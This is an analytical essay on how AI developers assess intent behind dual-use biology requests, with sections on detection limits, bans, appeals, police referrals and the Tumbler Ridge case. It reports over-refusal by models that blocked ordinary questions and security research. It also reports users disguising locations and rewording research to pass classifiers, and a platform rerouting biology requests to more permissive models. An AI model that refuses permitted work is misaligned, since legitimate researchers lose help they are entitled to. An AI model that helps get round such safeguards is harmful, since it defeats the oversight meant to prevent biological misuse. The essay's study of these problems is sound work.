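The chikungunya application is one of five biology cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report. All five involved working scientists. Anthropic does not name them and writes, "We do not assert that they intended harm."

| Research | What concerned Anthropic | What fits ordinary science |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya | The work could make the virus more harmful, at a military institute | It could help develop vaccines and treatments, and the applicants appeared to be civilians |
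| Bird flu in mammals | The virus could cause a pandemic, and the group probably had samples | A credible institution, and possible early warning of dangerous natural strains |
| Orthopoxviruses | The results could also help someone preserve or strengthen a virus | The stated work was on weakening the virus |
| Animal venoms | Some compounds could paralyse people, and the state supported the work | The stated aim was painkillers and other medicines |
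| Redesigned toxins | A national programme, and deliberately vague progress reports | A largely medical purpose |

Every row has an entry in the last column, and Anthropic did not report finding a plan to hurt anyone in any of these cases. The facts that worried the company also vary in how much they reveal about the scientist. The toxin researcher chose to make the progress reports vague but did not choose to have state support, and in many countries the state pays for most laboratory science. The venom researcher had cited articles about the dual-use risks of protein design, which Anthropic took as a sign of awareness, but a careful scientist would cite them too.

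The amount of help Claude gave also varied. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with it over several weeks, but Anthropic's classifiers restricted the work to the company's weakest models, which it estimates gave mainly clerical help with planning and data analysis. The orthopoxvirus applicant used a much stronger model, Claude Opus 5, to draft a whole application. A reviewer might rank the bird flu case as more serious based on subject alone, but the orthopoxvirus case as more serious based on uplift.

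Even knowing everything about a scientist's intentions might not settle a case. Anthropic points to Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most thought they were doing basic or defensive science because nobody had told them the programme's real goal. If one of them had used a chatbot, a reviewer could have read every message, correctly concluded that the user was sincere, and cleared someone who was helping to build a weapon.

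### What concealment proves

All five cases involved hidden access to Claude from places where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Everyone who uses Claude in those places has to hide their location, so among those users hiding it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence of intent. The ratio may be higher among users worldwide, but only because hiding a location shows which country someone is probably in, and using that to judge intent is a form of profile-based detection.

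Many of the people who get round these restrictions are scientists doing ordinary work. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, looked for signs of ChatGPT in the abstracts of preprints (papers posted before peer review). They trained a classifier on abstracts before and after ChatGPT had polished them, so that it would detect words ChatGPT overused, such as "delve". By August 2023, it found signs of ChatGPT in about 22% of preprints from China, where OpenAI prohibited access, and about 11% of preprints from countries where access was legal. The estimate is indirect, and some authors may have used other models. But the classifier found such signs in fewer than 5% of preprints written before ChatGPT existed, so false positives are too rare to explain the gap.

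Hiding the purpose of the work should be better evidence, because a regional restriction gives nobody a reason to do it, but refusals can give honest users a reason. In July 2026, users complained that Claude Fable 5 would not explain how a caterpillar becomes a butterfly (NDTV Profit, 2026, *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly*). Its safeguards were "intentionally broad", according to the model's own notice. The next month, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives but kept blocking dual-use work such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Honest virologists and toxicologists therefore still have a motive to make their work sound milder than it is.

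A developer that blocks too much can make concealment a weaker warning sign, because more honest users start to disguise their work to avoid refusals. To use invented figures, suppose 60% of dangerous users disguise their purpose. If the model rarely refuses honest virologists and only 2% of them disguise their work, concealment is 30 times as common among dangerous users as among honest virologists. If the model constantly refuses honest virologists and 30% of them start to disguise their work, concealment is only twice as common among dangerous users.

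A reviewer also needs to know who hid what, and from whom. In the chikungunya and orthopoxvirus cases, intermediaries did much of the hiding. The platform's developers disguised its location, and the orthopoxvirus applicant used a reseller's account with a randomly generated email address. This is weak evidence about the scientists' intent, because they may have known little about how their requests reached Claude. The toxin researcher, however, personally told Claude to keep the descriptions in quarterly progress reports vague. Since Claude was helping to write the reports, the vagueness was probably meant mainly to keep information from their readers. Both a weapons programme and a laboratory hoping to patent a drug might want that.

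The platform's later activity is harder, though not impossible, to explain innocently. After Anthropic's bans in May, the platform's developers used Claude to write much of the code that diverted biology requests to more permissive models, and described the task as reducing excessive refusals. Documents sent to Claude from the chikungunya project also began to describe the changes to the virus as losses of function instead of gains. The scientists may have reworded them to get past the classifier, or the research may really have produced weaker viruses. A specialist could compare the old and new descriptions with the experiments themselves. If the descriptions had changed but the experiments had not, disguise would be the better explanation, but the reviewer still wouldn't know whether the scientists were hiding a weapon or avoiding another refusal.

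### A limit on any detector or reviewer

The difficulty of telling such users apart has a mathematical form. Suppose dangerous users produce each possible record $x$ with probability $P_D(x)$ and legitimate users with probability $P_L(x)$. The total variation distance between the two groups is

$$\mathrm{TV}(P_D,P_L)=\max_A\,|P_D(A)-P_L(A)|=\tfrac12\sum_x|P_D(x)-P_L(x)|,$$

where $A$ can be any set of records. The distance is 0 if the two groups produce the same records equally often and 1 if they never produce the same record.

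If a detector flags the records in a set $A$, its recall is $R=P_D(A)$ and its false-positive rate is $f=P_L(A)$. The distance is the largest difference that any set can give, so

$$R-f\le \mathrm{TV}(P_D,P_L).$$

If the distance is 0.3 and the developer will accept a false-positive rate of 1%, recall is at most 31%. Improving the detector cannot raise this limit without new evidence. If 10 in a million users are dangerous, the developer would find about 3 of them at best and flag about 10,000 legitimate users.

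*Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), a paper about monitoring AI agents, uses this standard result to show that a detector can't distinguish healthy from failing runs if both leave identical records. The same limit applies to a human reviewer, however experienced, who has only the same record. A specialist who recognises the laboratory and knows its reputation has additional evidence, which changes the calculation.

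An invented example shows where the distance comes from. Suppose a developer sorts the histories of its biology users into three groups.

| What the history contains | Dangerous users | Legitimate users | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions only | 20% | 50% | 30 points |
| Requests for detailed laboratory help | 50% | 45% | 5 points |
| Such requests, with conflicting accounts of their purpose | 30% | 5% | 25 points |

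The differences add up to 60 points, and half of that gives a distance of 0.3. A developer that flags everyone who asked for detailed laboratory help has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 50%. The 30-point gap between them is the largest this distance allows. *Information-Theoretic Thresholds for Planted Dense Cycles* (2024), a paper on detecting hidden patterns in networks, states the rule that the error rates of the best possible test add up to one minus the distance. Here the developer misses 20% of dangerous users and flags 50% of legitimate ones, so the error rates add up to 70%, or one minus 0.3.

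But few developers would accept flagging half of their legitimate biology users. To keep the false-positive rate at 1%, this developer could flag only a random fifth of the people who gave conflicting accounts, and its recall would be 6%. Recall at a tolerable false-positive rate can therefore be far below the ceiling of 31%.

The limit is tighter for specialists, whose records resemble those of dangerous users most closely. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, derives a version for groups while analysing software that tries to recognise AI-written essays. For any group $G$, the false-positive rate $f_G$ satisfies

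$$f_G\ge R-\mathrm{TV}(P_D,P_G).$$

If the distance between virologists' records and those of dangerous users were only 0.1, a detector with 60% recall would flag at least half of all virologists. Garland uses the formula to explain why essay detectors so often flag students who write in a second language. The formula also applies to misuse, but his distance estimates for essays do not.

Nobody knows the distance for catastrophic misuse, because developers have too few records from people who were pursuing it. Test results give a minimum, which is recall minus the false-positive rate. For Magnet's capability inventory this minimum is about 0.71, but the test included no group of working specialists, so the distance between attackers and virologists could be far smaller.

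### Evidence that widens the distance

New evidence can increase the distance but never reduce it, because a reviewer can ignore anything unhelpful. Garland suggests that universities ask students for drafts or an oral defence instead of relying on one finished essay. A longer history of a user's requests can similarly help a developer. Garland cites earlier work showing that the number of independent samples needed for reliable detection rises with the inverse square of the distance, so halving the distance roughly quadruples the number needed. But more history doesn't help if an attacker and a vaccine researcher send the same requests every month.

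A developer could ask the user about their purpose. An honest scientist can usually explain why an experiment is necessary and what will happen to the results. A liar can invent an explanation, but the reviewer can compare it with later requests. Questions also warn a dangerous user that someone is watching, so they suit cases where an innocent explanation is likely. OpenAI's outline mentions appeals after a decision but no conversation with the user before one. Asking the user before deciding could spare some researchers a wrongful ban.

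An institution's confirmation is harder to fake. Suppose that in the example above the developer asks everyone who wanted detailed laboratory help to find an institution that will vouch for them. If 60% of the legitimate users and 10% of the dangerous ones succeed, regardless of what else is in their histories, the distance rises from 0.3 to 0.52, and the best possible recall at a 1% false-positive rate rises from 6% to 13.5%. The developer would still miss most dangerous users, and 40% of the legitimate ones would have no institution to vouch for them.

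This check works best against people acting alone. A scientist in a state weapons programme works for a real institution that would confirm the research, and Anthropic described the bird flu researcher's institutional context as credible. For such users, the reviewer has to assess the institution itself, for example by checking what it has published and whether outside inspectors have visited.

Governments and other companies may know things that appear in no chat log, such as who funds a laboratory or what equipment it has bought. In the venom case, Anthropic drew on international compliance assessments that raised concerns about weapons-related uses of AI with that class of toxins in the researcher's location. The assessments made the project more worrying, but they apply equally to every toxin scientist there, so they can't show which one is helping to make a weapon. Intelligence about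 a particular laboratory would be much stronger evidence, although a company may be unable to check what a government tells it, and governments can be wrong or have their own reasons for accusing a rival's scientists.

### Whether to judge intent at all

Given these limits, a developer might stop trying to judge what users intend and consider only how dangerous their work is. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), which describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5, makes the best case for this. When an earlier model, o3, received two requests for the same information about igniting fireworks material from a distance, it answered the neutral one in detail and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious. Judging intent protected nobody, because a dangerous user could choose the neutral wording.

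OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5 to judge its own answer. In the main stage of training, each answer received a safety score $s$ and a helpfulness score $h$, both between 0 and 1, and the reward was

$$r=h\times s.$$

A fully unsafe answer received no reward, however politely the user had asked. For a dual-use question, the model could still earn a high reward by giving general information without practical instructions. Yuan and colleagues compared the method with refusal training on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The method made answers to dual-use questions safer, did about as well on openly malicious ones, and made the remaining failures less severe. Their one exception was that the model should refuse someone who clearly states a wish to cause harm, even if the information is otherwise allowed.

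A reviewer could apply the same principle to a user's whole history by asking what the work would enable if it continued. This would catch a Biopreparat scientist who didn't know the programme's goal. It would also cover accidents, since a dangerous virus can escape from the laboratory of someone who meant well. And the reviewer would not have to accuse anyone of wanting to kill people when the evidence can't show that they do.

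One argument for judging intent is that if vaccine research and weapons research require the same experiment, a rule based only on danger has to allow both or block both. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), which tests models on matched versions of the same task, argues that models should give full help for a benign purpose, limited help when the purpose is ambiguous, and none for a malicious one. Intent also matters after the developer blocks someone. A scientist will probably complain or look for another tool. Someone determined to cause an epidemic may look for other ways to do it, and an authority might still be able to stop them, but a developer that never asks about intent can't tell them from the scientist.

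The test results weaken this case when a prompt is the only evidence. *OpenSafeIntent* found that a minor rewording could change how models behaved, which was also the problem with o3. Anthropic concludes that nobody can reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical dual-use areas, so a classifier can't allow the beneficial work while preventing the harmful work. It thinks verified access is the only safe way to offer frontier biological capabilities. The developer then judges a user's purpose at a stage when it can ask for documents and contact an employer. Weber also wants to limit these tools to trusted researchers.

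Developers who judge danger rather than intent still face controversy, because people disagree about danger too, as Andersen's objection to the five cases shows. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI are being asked to make value judgements for a whole society without democratic oversight, according to WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026). His criticism applies whether a company is deciding which experiments are too dangerous or which scientists are lying.

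Danger is a better basis than intent for deciding what a model should supply, since the developer can examine an answer directly and a mistake only deprives the user of some help. Accusing a named person requires evidence of intent, which Anthropic did not claim to have in the biology cases. It banned the venom and toxin researchers for using Claude from regions where it isn't available, so it did not have to decide whether their work was too dangerous or their motives were bad. That rule would not apply to a laboratory doing the same research under its own name in a permitted country.

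## Limiting, banning or reporting a user

A developer that cannot tell what a flagged user intends still has to decide what to do about them. It can monitor the account more closely, restrict what the model will answer, suspend or ban the user, or report them to the police or another authority. The more an action would hurt an innocent person, the more evidence the developer should have before choosing it. The entries below are rough judgements, not any company's policy.

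| Response | Evidence it should require | Harm to an innocent user | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | A weak sign, such as a run of questions on a sensitive subject | Loss of privacy | It can stop, but staff may already have read the conversations |
| Restricted answers | Good reason to think the work is dangerous, whatever its purpose | Slower or interrupted work | Yes, at once |
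| Temporary suspension | A probable breach of the rules | Days without the service | Yes, and it ends by itself |
| Blocked identifier or ban | A clear breach that a person has confirmed | Lost work, records and money | Usually, if an appeal succeeds |
| Referral | Specific reasons to believe the user may hurt people | A police visit, a search or an arrest | No |

Evidence can justify one response without justifying another. Anthropic could ban the venom and toxin researchers because it had clear evidence that they had broken its regional rules, but that evidence would have been a poor reason to call the police. A developer can also combine responses, for example by restricting dangerous answers immediately while a reviewer spends a week checking who the user is.

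The harm from wrongly restricting a user depends partly on what other services the company provides. Google may restrict a Gemini account after repeated violations, and in some cases this affects the user's entire Google account, according to the Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức. Someone wrongly flagged for a question about toxins could lose their email too.

### OpenAI's rules for biology and chemistry

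OpenAI has published some of the steps it takes when people send suspicious biological or chemical requests through other companies' apps. In the mildest step, OpenAI may run further checks before showing any of an answer, instead of displaying it as the model writes it. If the answer fails the checks, the user receives nothing. An innocent user whose answer passes waits only a few extra seconds.

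In the next published step for an individual, which is far more severe, OpenAI blocks the safety identifier that the app sends with that person's requests. It does this when it has "high confidence" that the person has violated its policies, and every later request to GPT-5 then returns an error. OpenAI says it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier. It does not define high confidence as a number, but even if 99% of blocks were correct, 10 of every 1,000 people blocked would be innocent, and OpenAI could not unblock them.

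The app's owner can have OpenAI send warnings and deactivation notices to the owner's support staff, who may know that a customer works in a hospital laboratory. However, OpenAI's instructions describe no way for those staff to get a mistaken block lifted. OpenAI also tells owners to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, so an owner who follows the instructions can do little for a customer blocked by mistake.

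OpenAI responds more gradually to requests for child sexual abuse material. Business Today's *ChatGPT can suspend accounts over CSAM requests* reports that ChatGPT ends the conversation and shows a warning, and that OpenAI may also suspend the account temporarily. If it does, it emails the user the reason for the suspension and its length. Repeated violations can lead to longer suspensions or, after a separate review, permanent closure.

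A temporary suspension would arguably make more sense in biology, where far more of the flagged users have a legitimate reason for asking. It would give a reviewer time to contact an employer or consult a specialist while the model provides no further help. But it would also warn a dangerous user, who could use the time to find another service.

### What a ban achieves and what it costs

A ban immediately stops the system from helping that account. OpenAI says it may also ban the same user's other accounts and try to detect new ones. These measures could end the project of a novice who depends on the model at every stage. But a ban doesn't take back what the user has already obtained, so a later ban achieves less.

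A ban also stops the developer from observing the user. While an account is open, staff can see whether the user's project is advancing and collect evidence for a referral. After a ban, the user may move to another company's model or return under another name, as happened when Anthropic banned the accounts it attributed to Alibaba.

Whether to ban a dangerous user or keep watching them depends largely on how good the other available models are. Suppose, using invented figures, that a banned user has a 50% chance of finding equivalent help elsewhere. If the developer instead leaves the account open with restricted answers, the user has a 10% chance of getting that help despite the restrictions and a 20% chance of finding it elsewhere. Watching is then safer, because the total chance of the user getting help is 30% rather than 50%. If no other model were nearly as good, the chance of finding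 help elsewhere might be 2% either way, and a ban would be safer because the total would be 2% rather than 12%. The company with the most capable model therefore has the strongest reason to ban people quickly.

Some legitimate users have already found alternatives. Matt Brown, a consultant at the security firm Brown Fine Security, used GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download and run, to find hidden Bluetooth commands in a gas monitor attached to his propane tank. He suggested that overly cautious safeguards were encouraging him to invest in hardware and other models, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads*. An attacker with the same skills could do the same, and no developer would see the requests.

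Companies can make a ban more effective by sharing what they know about the user. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation of a Cambodia-based group that began with a lead from WhatsApp. OpenAI later passed further information to other companies and the authorities. Sharing could similarly help one company recognise a user whom another had banned for pursuing a biological weapon. But it would also spread mistakes. A virologist whom one company wrongly banned might lose access to several services, and a successful appeal to that company would not necessarily correct the others' records.

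### Appeals and mistaken bans

OpenAI lets users appeal against its decisions and says it reviews each appeal, but some users doubt that the reviews are thorough. In November 2026 the Russian-language report *Пользователи ChatGPT жалуются на внезапные блокировки аккаунтов без предупреждения* (2026) collected complaints from people, including subscribers paying $200 a month, who said OpenAI had closed their accounts without warning and that they had lost their conversations and notes. One said OpenAI had rejected one appeal after several minutes and another after about a minute. Another said the company had banned them over a supposed link to an account it had closed earlier, which would be a serious consequence if the link was mistaken. None of these complaints has been independently confirmed, and OpenAI had not said how many people it had banned or how many bans were mistakes.

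The best-documented dispute concerns log4j, a security researcher who posted in October 2026 about gaining full control of their own 2025 Samsung television to find out what data it collected. OpenAI disabled log4j's account about two days later, on 23 October. CafeF's *Chuyên gia bảo mật bị OpenAI khóa tài khoản "oan" chỉ vì làm việc này* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave "Cyber Abuse" as the reason in an email with a button for appeals, but did not say what log4j had done wrong.

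Log4j said they had used OpenAI's tools only for reverse engineering (taking finished software apart to learn how it works), not to find or exploit vulnerabilities. They blamed the ban on a primitive classifier and estimated the loss at about $500. Tom's Hardware's *Cybersecurity bounty hunter says Samsung TVs use AI to record audio* connects the ban with the television, but log4j's post about the ban did not mention it. Kiến Thức reported that, as of 28 October, OpenAI had not confirmed which activity led to the flag.

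According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI engineer Tarun Gogineni later wrote that users should not be banned simply for reverse-engineering devices. He called the blocks largely accidental and said the company was fixing the problem. His remarks make log4j's account more plausible but don't confirm it, because he was describing restrictions on Codex in general. Someone reverse-engineering their own television could send the model requests similar to those of someone preparing to attack other people's televisions, and only OpenAI has the logs.

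The ban didn't stop Log4j's work. Log4j had been buying computers to run AI models at home for about two weeks before the ban, partly because OpenAI's cyber safeguards kept interrupting the work. Log4j bought three more afterwards, but said the expense made sense only for someone with $50,000 to $100,000 to spare. A mistaken ban would therefore do more damage to a student or a small laboratory than to a well-funded researcher.

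Other companies make similar mistakes. Anthropic acknowledged that tighter controls on outside software connected to Claude had automatically banned some users in error, and said it was reversing those bans, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third party harnesses*. Those controls enforced a commercial rule unrelated to weapons. In a case closer to log4j's, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning* (2026) mentions a Reddit user who said Anthropic had suspended their account over reverse engineering and then reinstated it.

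An appeal, like a second automated check, is most useful if it brings in evidence the developer didn't have before. A human reviewer who took no part in the first decision could consider a contract, an ethics approval or a letter from a laboratory. But the user needs to know roughly what they are accused of to choose the right document, and an email that gives only the label "Cyber Abuse" doesn't tell them. Developers have a reason to be vague, because a detailed explanation would teach attackers what triggers the detector. They could still name the project or the dates in question without revealing how they detected the activity.

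A developer can also use successful appeals to estimate the minimum share of its bans that were mistakes. If 40 of 1,000 banned users win their appeals, at least 4% of the bans were mistakes, assuming the reversals were right. The real share could be much higher, because some innocent people never appeal and others lose their appeals.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

A developer can also fail by doing too little. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educator at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School before killing herself. Two more people went to hospital with serious injuries.

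OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account about seven months before the shooting. The company confirmed that its abuse detection work had identified the account in June 2025, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* (2026). OpenAI considered telling the police but decided against it. Its threshold was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others," according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026), and the company said it had found no credible or imminent planning. It contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police after the shooting.

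OpenAI defended its high threshold for reporting users by saying that unannounced police visits can distress a young person and their family, and that reports raise privacy concerns. These concerns are real, but OpenAI was describing its general policy, and they don't show that its decision about this account was right.

Journalists have reported more than OpenAI has confirmed. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) recounts the Wall Street Journal's finding that some of the company's safety staff had wanted to alert the police after the ban. Van Rootselaar later used a second account, whose contents OpenAI has not disclosed. Mark Follman of the magazine Mother Jones read significant portions of her ChatGPT history and published his findings in September 2026. He describes long fantasies about mass killing, discussions of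 firearms and explosives, and violent images she had uploaded. He also reports that she asked on the day of the attack when school shootings usually take place.

Follman also reports that ChatGPT sometimes refused her violent requests and sometimes answered them. He asked OpenAI whether its systems had ever flagged the second account, and the company declined to answer. This is probably the most important unanswered question about the ban. A flag would have given OpenAI another chance to consider a referral, but without one, the ban left the company knowing less about a person it had already judged dangerous enough to exclude.

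British Columbia goes further in a lawsuit it filed in San Francisco on 21 September 2026 against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026), the province cites the Wall Street Journal and whistleblowers in alleging that safety staff recommended contacting the police, that the company's leaders did not act, and that OpenAI deactivated the account without permanently blocking the user. The province wants compensation for costs including rebuilding the school, and a court order requiring OpenAI to change how it handles conversations that could lead to violence. More than 30 relatives of victims and survivors have brought separate cases. OpenAI called the shooting an unspeakable tragedy and said it remained committed to working with governments and the police.

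The province also argues that a warning would have prevented the attack, and its premier, David Eby, said much the same in February. This is the hardest claim to prove. Police already knew about Van Rootselaar's mental health problems and had once removed guns from the home before returning them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI's ban of Canada school shooter's account raises scrutiny*. They might have treated a report from OpenAI as one more sign of a troubled household. But police knew about the guns and OpenAI knew about the conversations, and these facts are more alarming together than separately. A referral could have given police both seven months before the attack.

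Whether OpenAI was right not to report the user also depends on how many similar accounts it had flagged. If it had banned 5,000 people for comparable conversations and one became a killer, reporting all of them would have meant 4,999 police inquiries about people who went on to harm nobody. If it had banned only 20, the decision not to report them would be much harder to defend. Published descriptions of the case don't include this number.

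OpenAI says it would refer the first account to the police if it discovered it today, and that it has improved its detection of people who return after a ban. In April 2026 the company still described its standard as an "imminent and credible" risk, but it now seems to apply those words more flexibly when a user leaves out details such as the target. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had not taken meaningful steps to address the community's concerns.

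A company can also alert someone other than the police. OpenAI sometimes notifies parents when a teenager's linked account shows signs of acute distress, and in April it announced a "trusted contact" whom adults could choose in advance. These measures are meant for users who may need support, and contacting a relative could be less frightening than sending an officer. But it would be risky if the relative were the intended victim, and two of the people who died in Tumbler Ridge were the attacker's relatives.

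### When an attack never looks imminent

The Tumbler Ridge case shows that a ban can leave a dangerous person free to continue, and that people who read the same conversations can disagree about whether to call the police. It also shows a weakness in asking whether harm is imminent. The shooting came about seven months after the ban, so a reviewer who assessed the risk accurately in June 2025 might have concluded that no attack was about to happen.

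A biological project could take much longer. Its last visible sign may come months before any harm, so the harm might never appear imminent to a developer.

A better test would consider whether waiting gives up a chance to prevent the harm. Let $p$ be the chance that the user is dangerous, $H$ the harm they would do, and $q$ the chance that a report now would stop an attack that a later report would not. If $C_R$ is the cost of reporting an innocent person, a referral is worthwhile roughly when

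$$p\,q\,H > C_R.$$

Imminence matters because there may be no time for a later report, which makes $q$ larger. But $q$ can also be large early in a slow project if the developer is about to ban the user and lose the ability to monitor them.

Suppose a possible gunman has a 1 in 100 chance of being dangerous and, if dangerous, would kill 10 people. If reporting him now has a 30% chance of preventing an attack that would otherwise happen, the report saves 0.03 lives on average. A possible biological attacker might have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being dangerous but would, if dangerous, kill a million people. If reporting that person now has a 10% chance of preventing the attack, the report saves 10 lives on average, even though the person is a hundred times less likely to be dangerous than the possible gunman.

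These invented figures also show that if the harm is large enough, the formula can justify reporting thousands of virologists on almost no evidence. A developer could drop the requirement that harm be imminent but avoid this problem by still requiring it to be credible, with a minimum probability that applies however terrible the imagined outcome.

The Tumbler Ridge case is a poor guide to recognising a biological attacker. Van Rootselaar's conversations were openly violent enough for OpenAI to ban her for "misuses of our models in furtherance of violent activities". Someone working on a pathogen may write only about laboratory methods, so a developer that lowered its threshold for violent language would find few biological attackers, though it would find more users like Van Rootselaar.

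The right recipient for a report is also different. Local police can visit a teenager and remove guns from a house, but few officers can judge whether an experiment with a virus is unusual. In the United States, a developer could instead contact the FBI, which has coordinators for weapons of mass destruction in its field offices and can consult scientists.

### The users whom OpenAI suspended but did not report

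OpenAI has already had to decide whether to report people who asked about biological weapons. The Wall Street Journal published an investigation on 25 July 2026, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026). The newspaper said hundreds of users worldwide had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons and poisons, and had sometimes received detailed answers. Pearl's *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (2026) reports that specialists in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some answers "deadly accurate". OpenAI told the Journal that most of the questions were about poisons.

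OpenAI banned the users but did not tell the authorities. The company said it reports people when it identifies a credible real-world danger. The newspaper, whose sources included current and former employees of AI companies, found that people had asked Claude, Gemini and Grok similar questions.

The investigation also reported that executives told staff the models should not refuse too often, because refusals would block health researchers, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. That concern is legitimate, but when a model answers more questions, preventing misuse depends more on what the company does afterwards, so the decision about referrals becomes more important.

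These cases probably varied a great deal in seriousness. The Romanian report *ChatGPT, în centrul unui scandal uriaș* describes an exchange in which a user received detailed instructions for making a toxin and then mentioned killing their parents. If the summary is accurate, that user had named the victims and asked for the means, which is far more specific than asking about a pathogen. OpenAI would find it hard to justify not reporting this user unless it had strong evidence that they were joking or testing the model. The Journal could not establish whether the users in general wanted to build weapons or to see what the model would say.

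The worry that reports would overload the authorities is less persuasive when there are only hundreds of cases. A team of ten specialists could read 500 conversations in a few weeks and discard those that were obviously tests or homework. But the users lived in many countries, so no single agency could have visited them all.

### Whether the law requires a report

US law does not generally require AI companies to report people who ask about biological weapons or poisons, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*. Each company therefore sets its own rules. Federal law does require online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material when they become aware of it, but not to search for it. The federal Stored Communications Act allows communications providers to hand over a customer's messages if they believe in good faith that an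 emergency threatens someone with death or serious injury. It is uncertain how far that act applies to chatbots.

Canada's federal privacy law for businesses, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act, also allows companies to report users but does not require them to. A company may go to the police on its own initiative if it has reasonable grounds to believe that someone has broken the law or is about to. It may also disclose personal information in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. Privacy law would therefore have allowed OpenAI to report Van Rootselaar if it had judged the danger serious enough. After the shooting, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI officials to Ottawa to explain their safety procedures.

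The European Union comes closest to a general duty to report. Under Article 18 of its Digital Services Act, hosting services must promptly inform the authorities if they learn of anything that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. The duty covers crimes that are "likely to take place", even if they are not imminent. It applies to services that store information for their users, but it is unsettled whether a chatbot with saved conversations counts as one. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but it defines these as events that have already led to harm.

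Courts could also create a duty by ruling on the Tumbler Ridge cases. American law does not usually make one party liable for failing to prevent another's crime, but there are exceptions. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's supreme court held that a therapist whose patient threatens violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. A chatbot company is much less close to its users than a therapist is to a patient, and there is often no named victim to protect. But OpenAI's staff read and discussed Van Rootselaar's conversations, which weakens any argument that the company was only passing messages along.

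### Arguments over a duty to report

The best argument for a legal duty to report is that a company should not decide in private whether the public hears about a danger. Reporting customers can bring bad publicity and drive other customers away, so a company's executives have reasons to wait that are unrelated to the evidence. A duty would make the decision depend less on who is in charge, and it would apply equally to companies with less cautious policies. It would also address the main weakness of a ban, because the police can keep investigating someone who has moved to another model. Tracy Vaillancourt, who studies youth violence at the University of Ottawa, called OpenAI's decision a missed opportunity, though she accepted that protecting users' privacy was difficult.

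Cynthia Khoo, a technology and human rights lawyer, warned that AI companies could become "a private surveillance wing of law enforcement". People tell chatbots about frightening thoughts, illnesses and family disputes, and some would stop if they expected a company to pass their words to the police. People who want help resisting violent thoughts might be among the first to stop. In the United States, a law that made companies search for dangerous users could also turn the companies into government agents, so the constitutional limits on police searches might apply to their searches.

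Khoo also expects the loss of privacy to fall disproportionately on already marginalised people. A reviewer may find the same sentence more threatening when it comes from someone with a psychiatric diagnosis or a foreign name. An immigrant without secure status could also lose far more from a police visit than a citizen could. In an authoritarian country, a report about a supposed terrorist might put a harmless dissident in prison.

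A further objection is that the police would receive too many weak reports. Suppose a company spends $100 preparing each report and is fined $1 million if it fails to report a user who later attacks. If nobody penalises unnecessary reports, the company saves money by reporting everyone with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying out an attack. The police could then receive thousands of names for each real attacker. US services sent about 36 million reports of child sexual abuse material to the national centre that collects them in 2023, and many contained too little information for police to act on. There would be far fewer reports about biological weapons, so this objection is much stronger against a reporting duty that covers all violence.

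A narrower law could avoid some of these problems. It could require a report only when a trained person has reviewed the history and found specific evidence of a plan to kill people, and send reports about weapons to a specialist agency instead of the local police. It could also protect companies that decide reasonably and in good faith not to report, so they have less reason to report everyone. Such a law would probably have required a report on the user who mentioned killing their parents, and perhaps on Van Rootselaar, but not on Anthropic's chikungunya applicants, because the company found no plan to hurt anyone. If the applicants had been building a weapon for the state, a report to their local police would have achieved nothing, and only another government could have used the information.

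## Testing whether the detection works

A developer that bans or reports a user rarely finds out whether it was right. If no attack follows a ban, the ban may have prevented one, or the user may have been an honest scientist. The developer learns even less about the dangerous people it never flagged, who look like any other customers in its records.

Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, separate three questions about the misuse of an AI system: whether it can do a particular harmful thing, how well it does so, and whether people use it that way. They warn that evidence on the last question is skewed because people try to keep misuse secret. A detector's record has the same bias, since its known cases mostly involve people who hid their misuse badly.

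### Stopping a user in time

Recall counts a dangerous user as caught even if the flag comes after they have everything they need. A more useful measure is the share of dangerous users whom the developer stops before they have enough of the project to finish it without further help.

Suppose a project needs 40 risky exchanges with the model. Each has an independent 5% chance of detection, and detection ends the project. The share of users who finish is

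$$(1-0.05)^{40}\approx 13\%.$$

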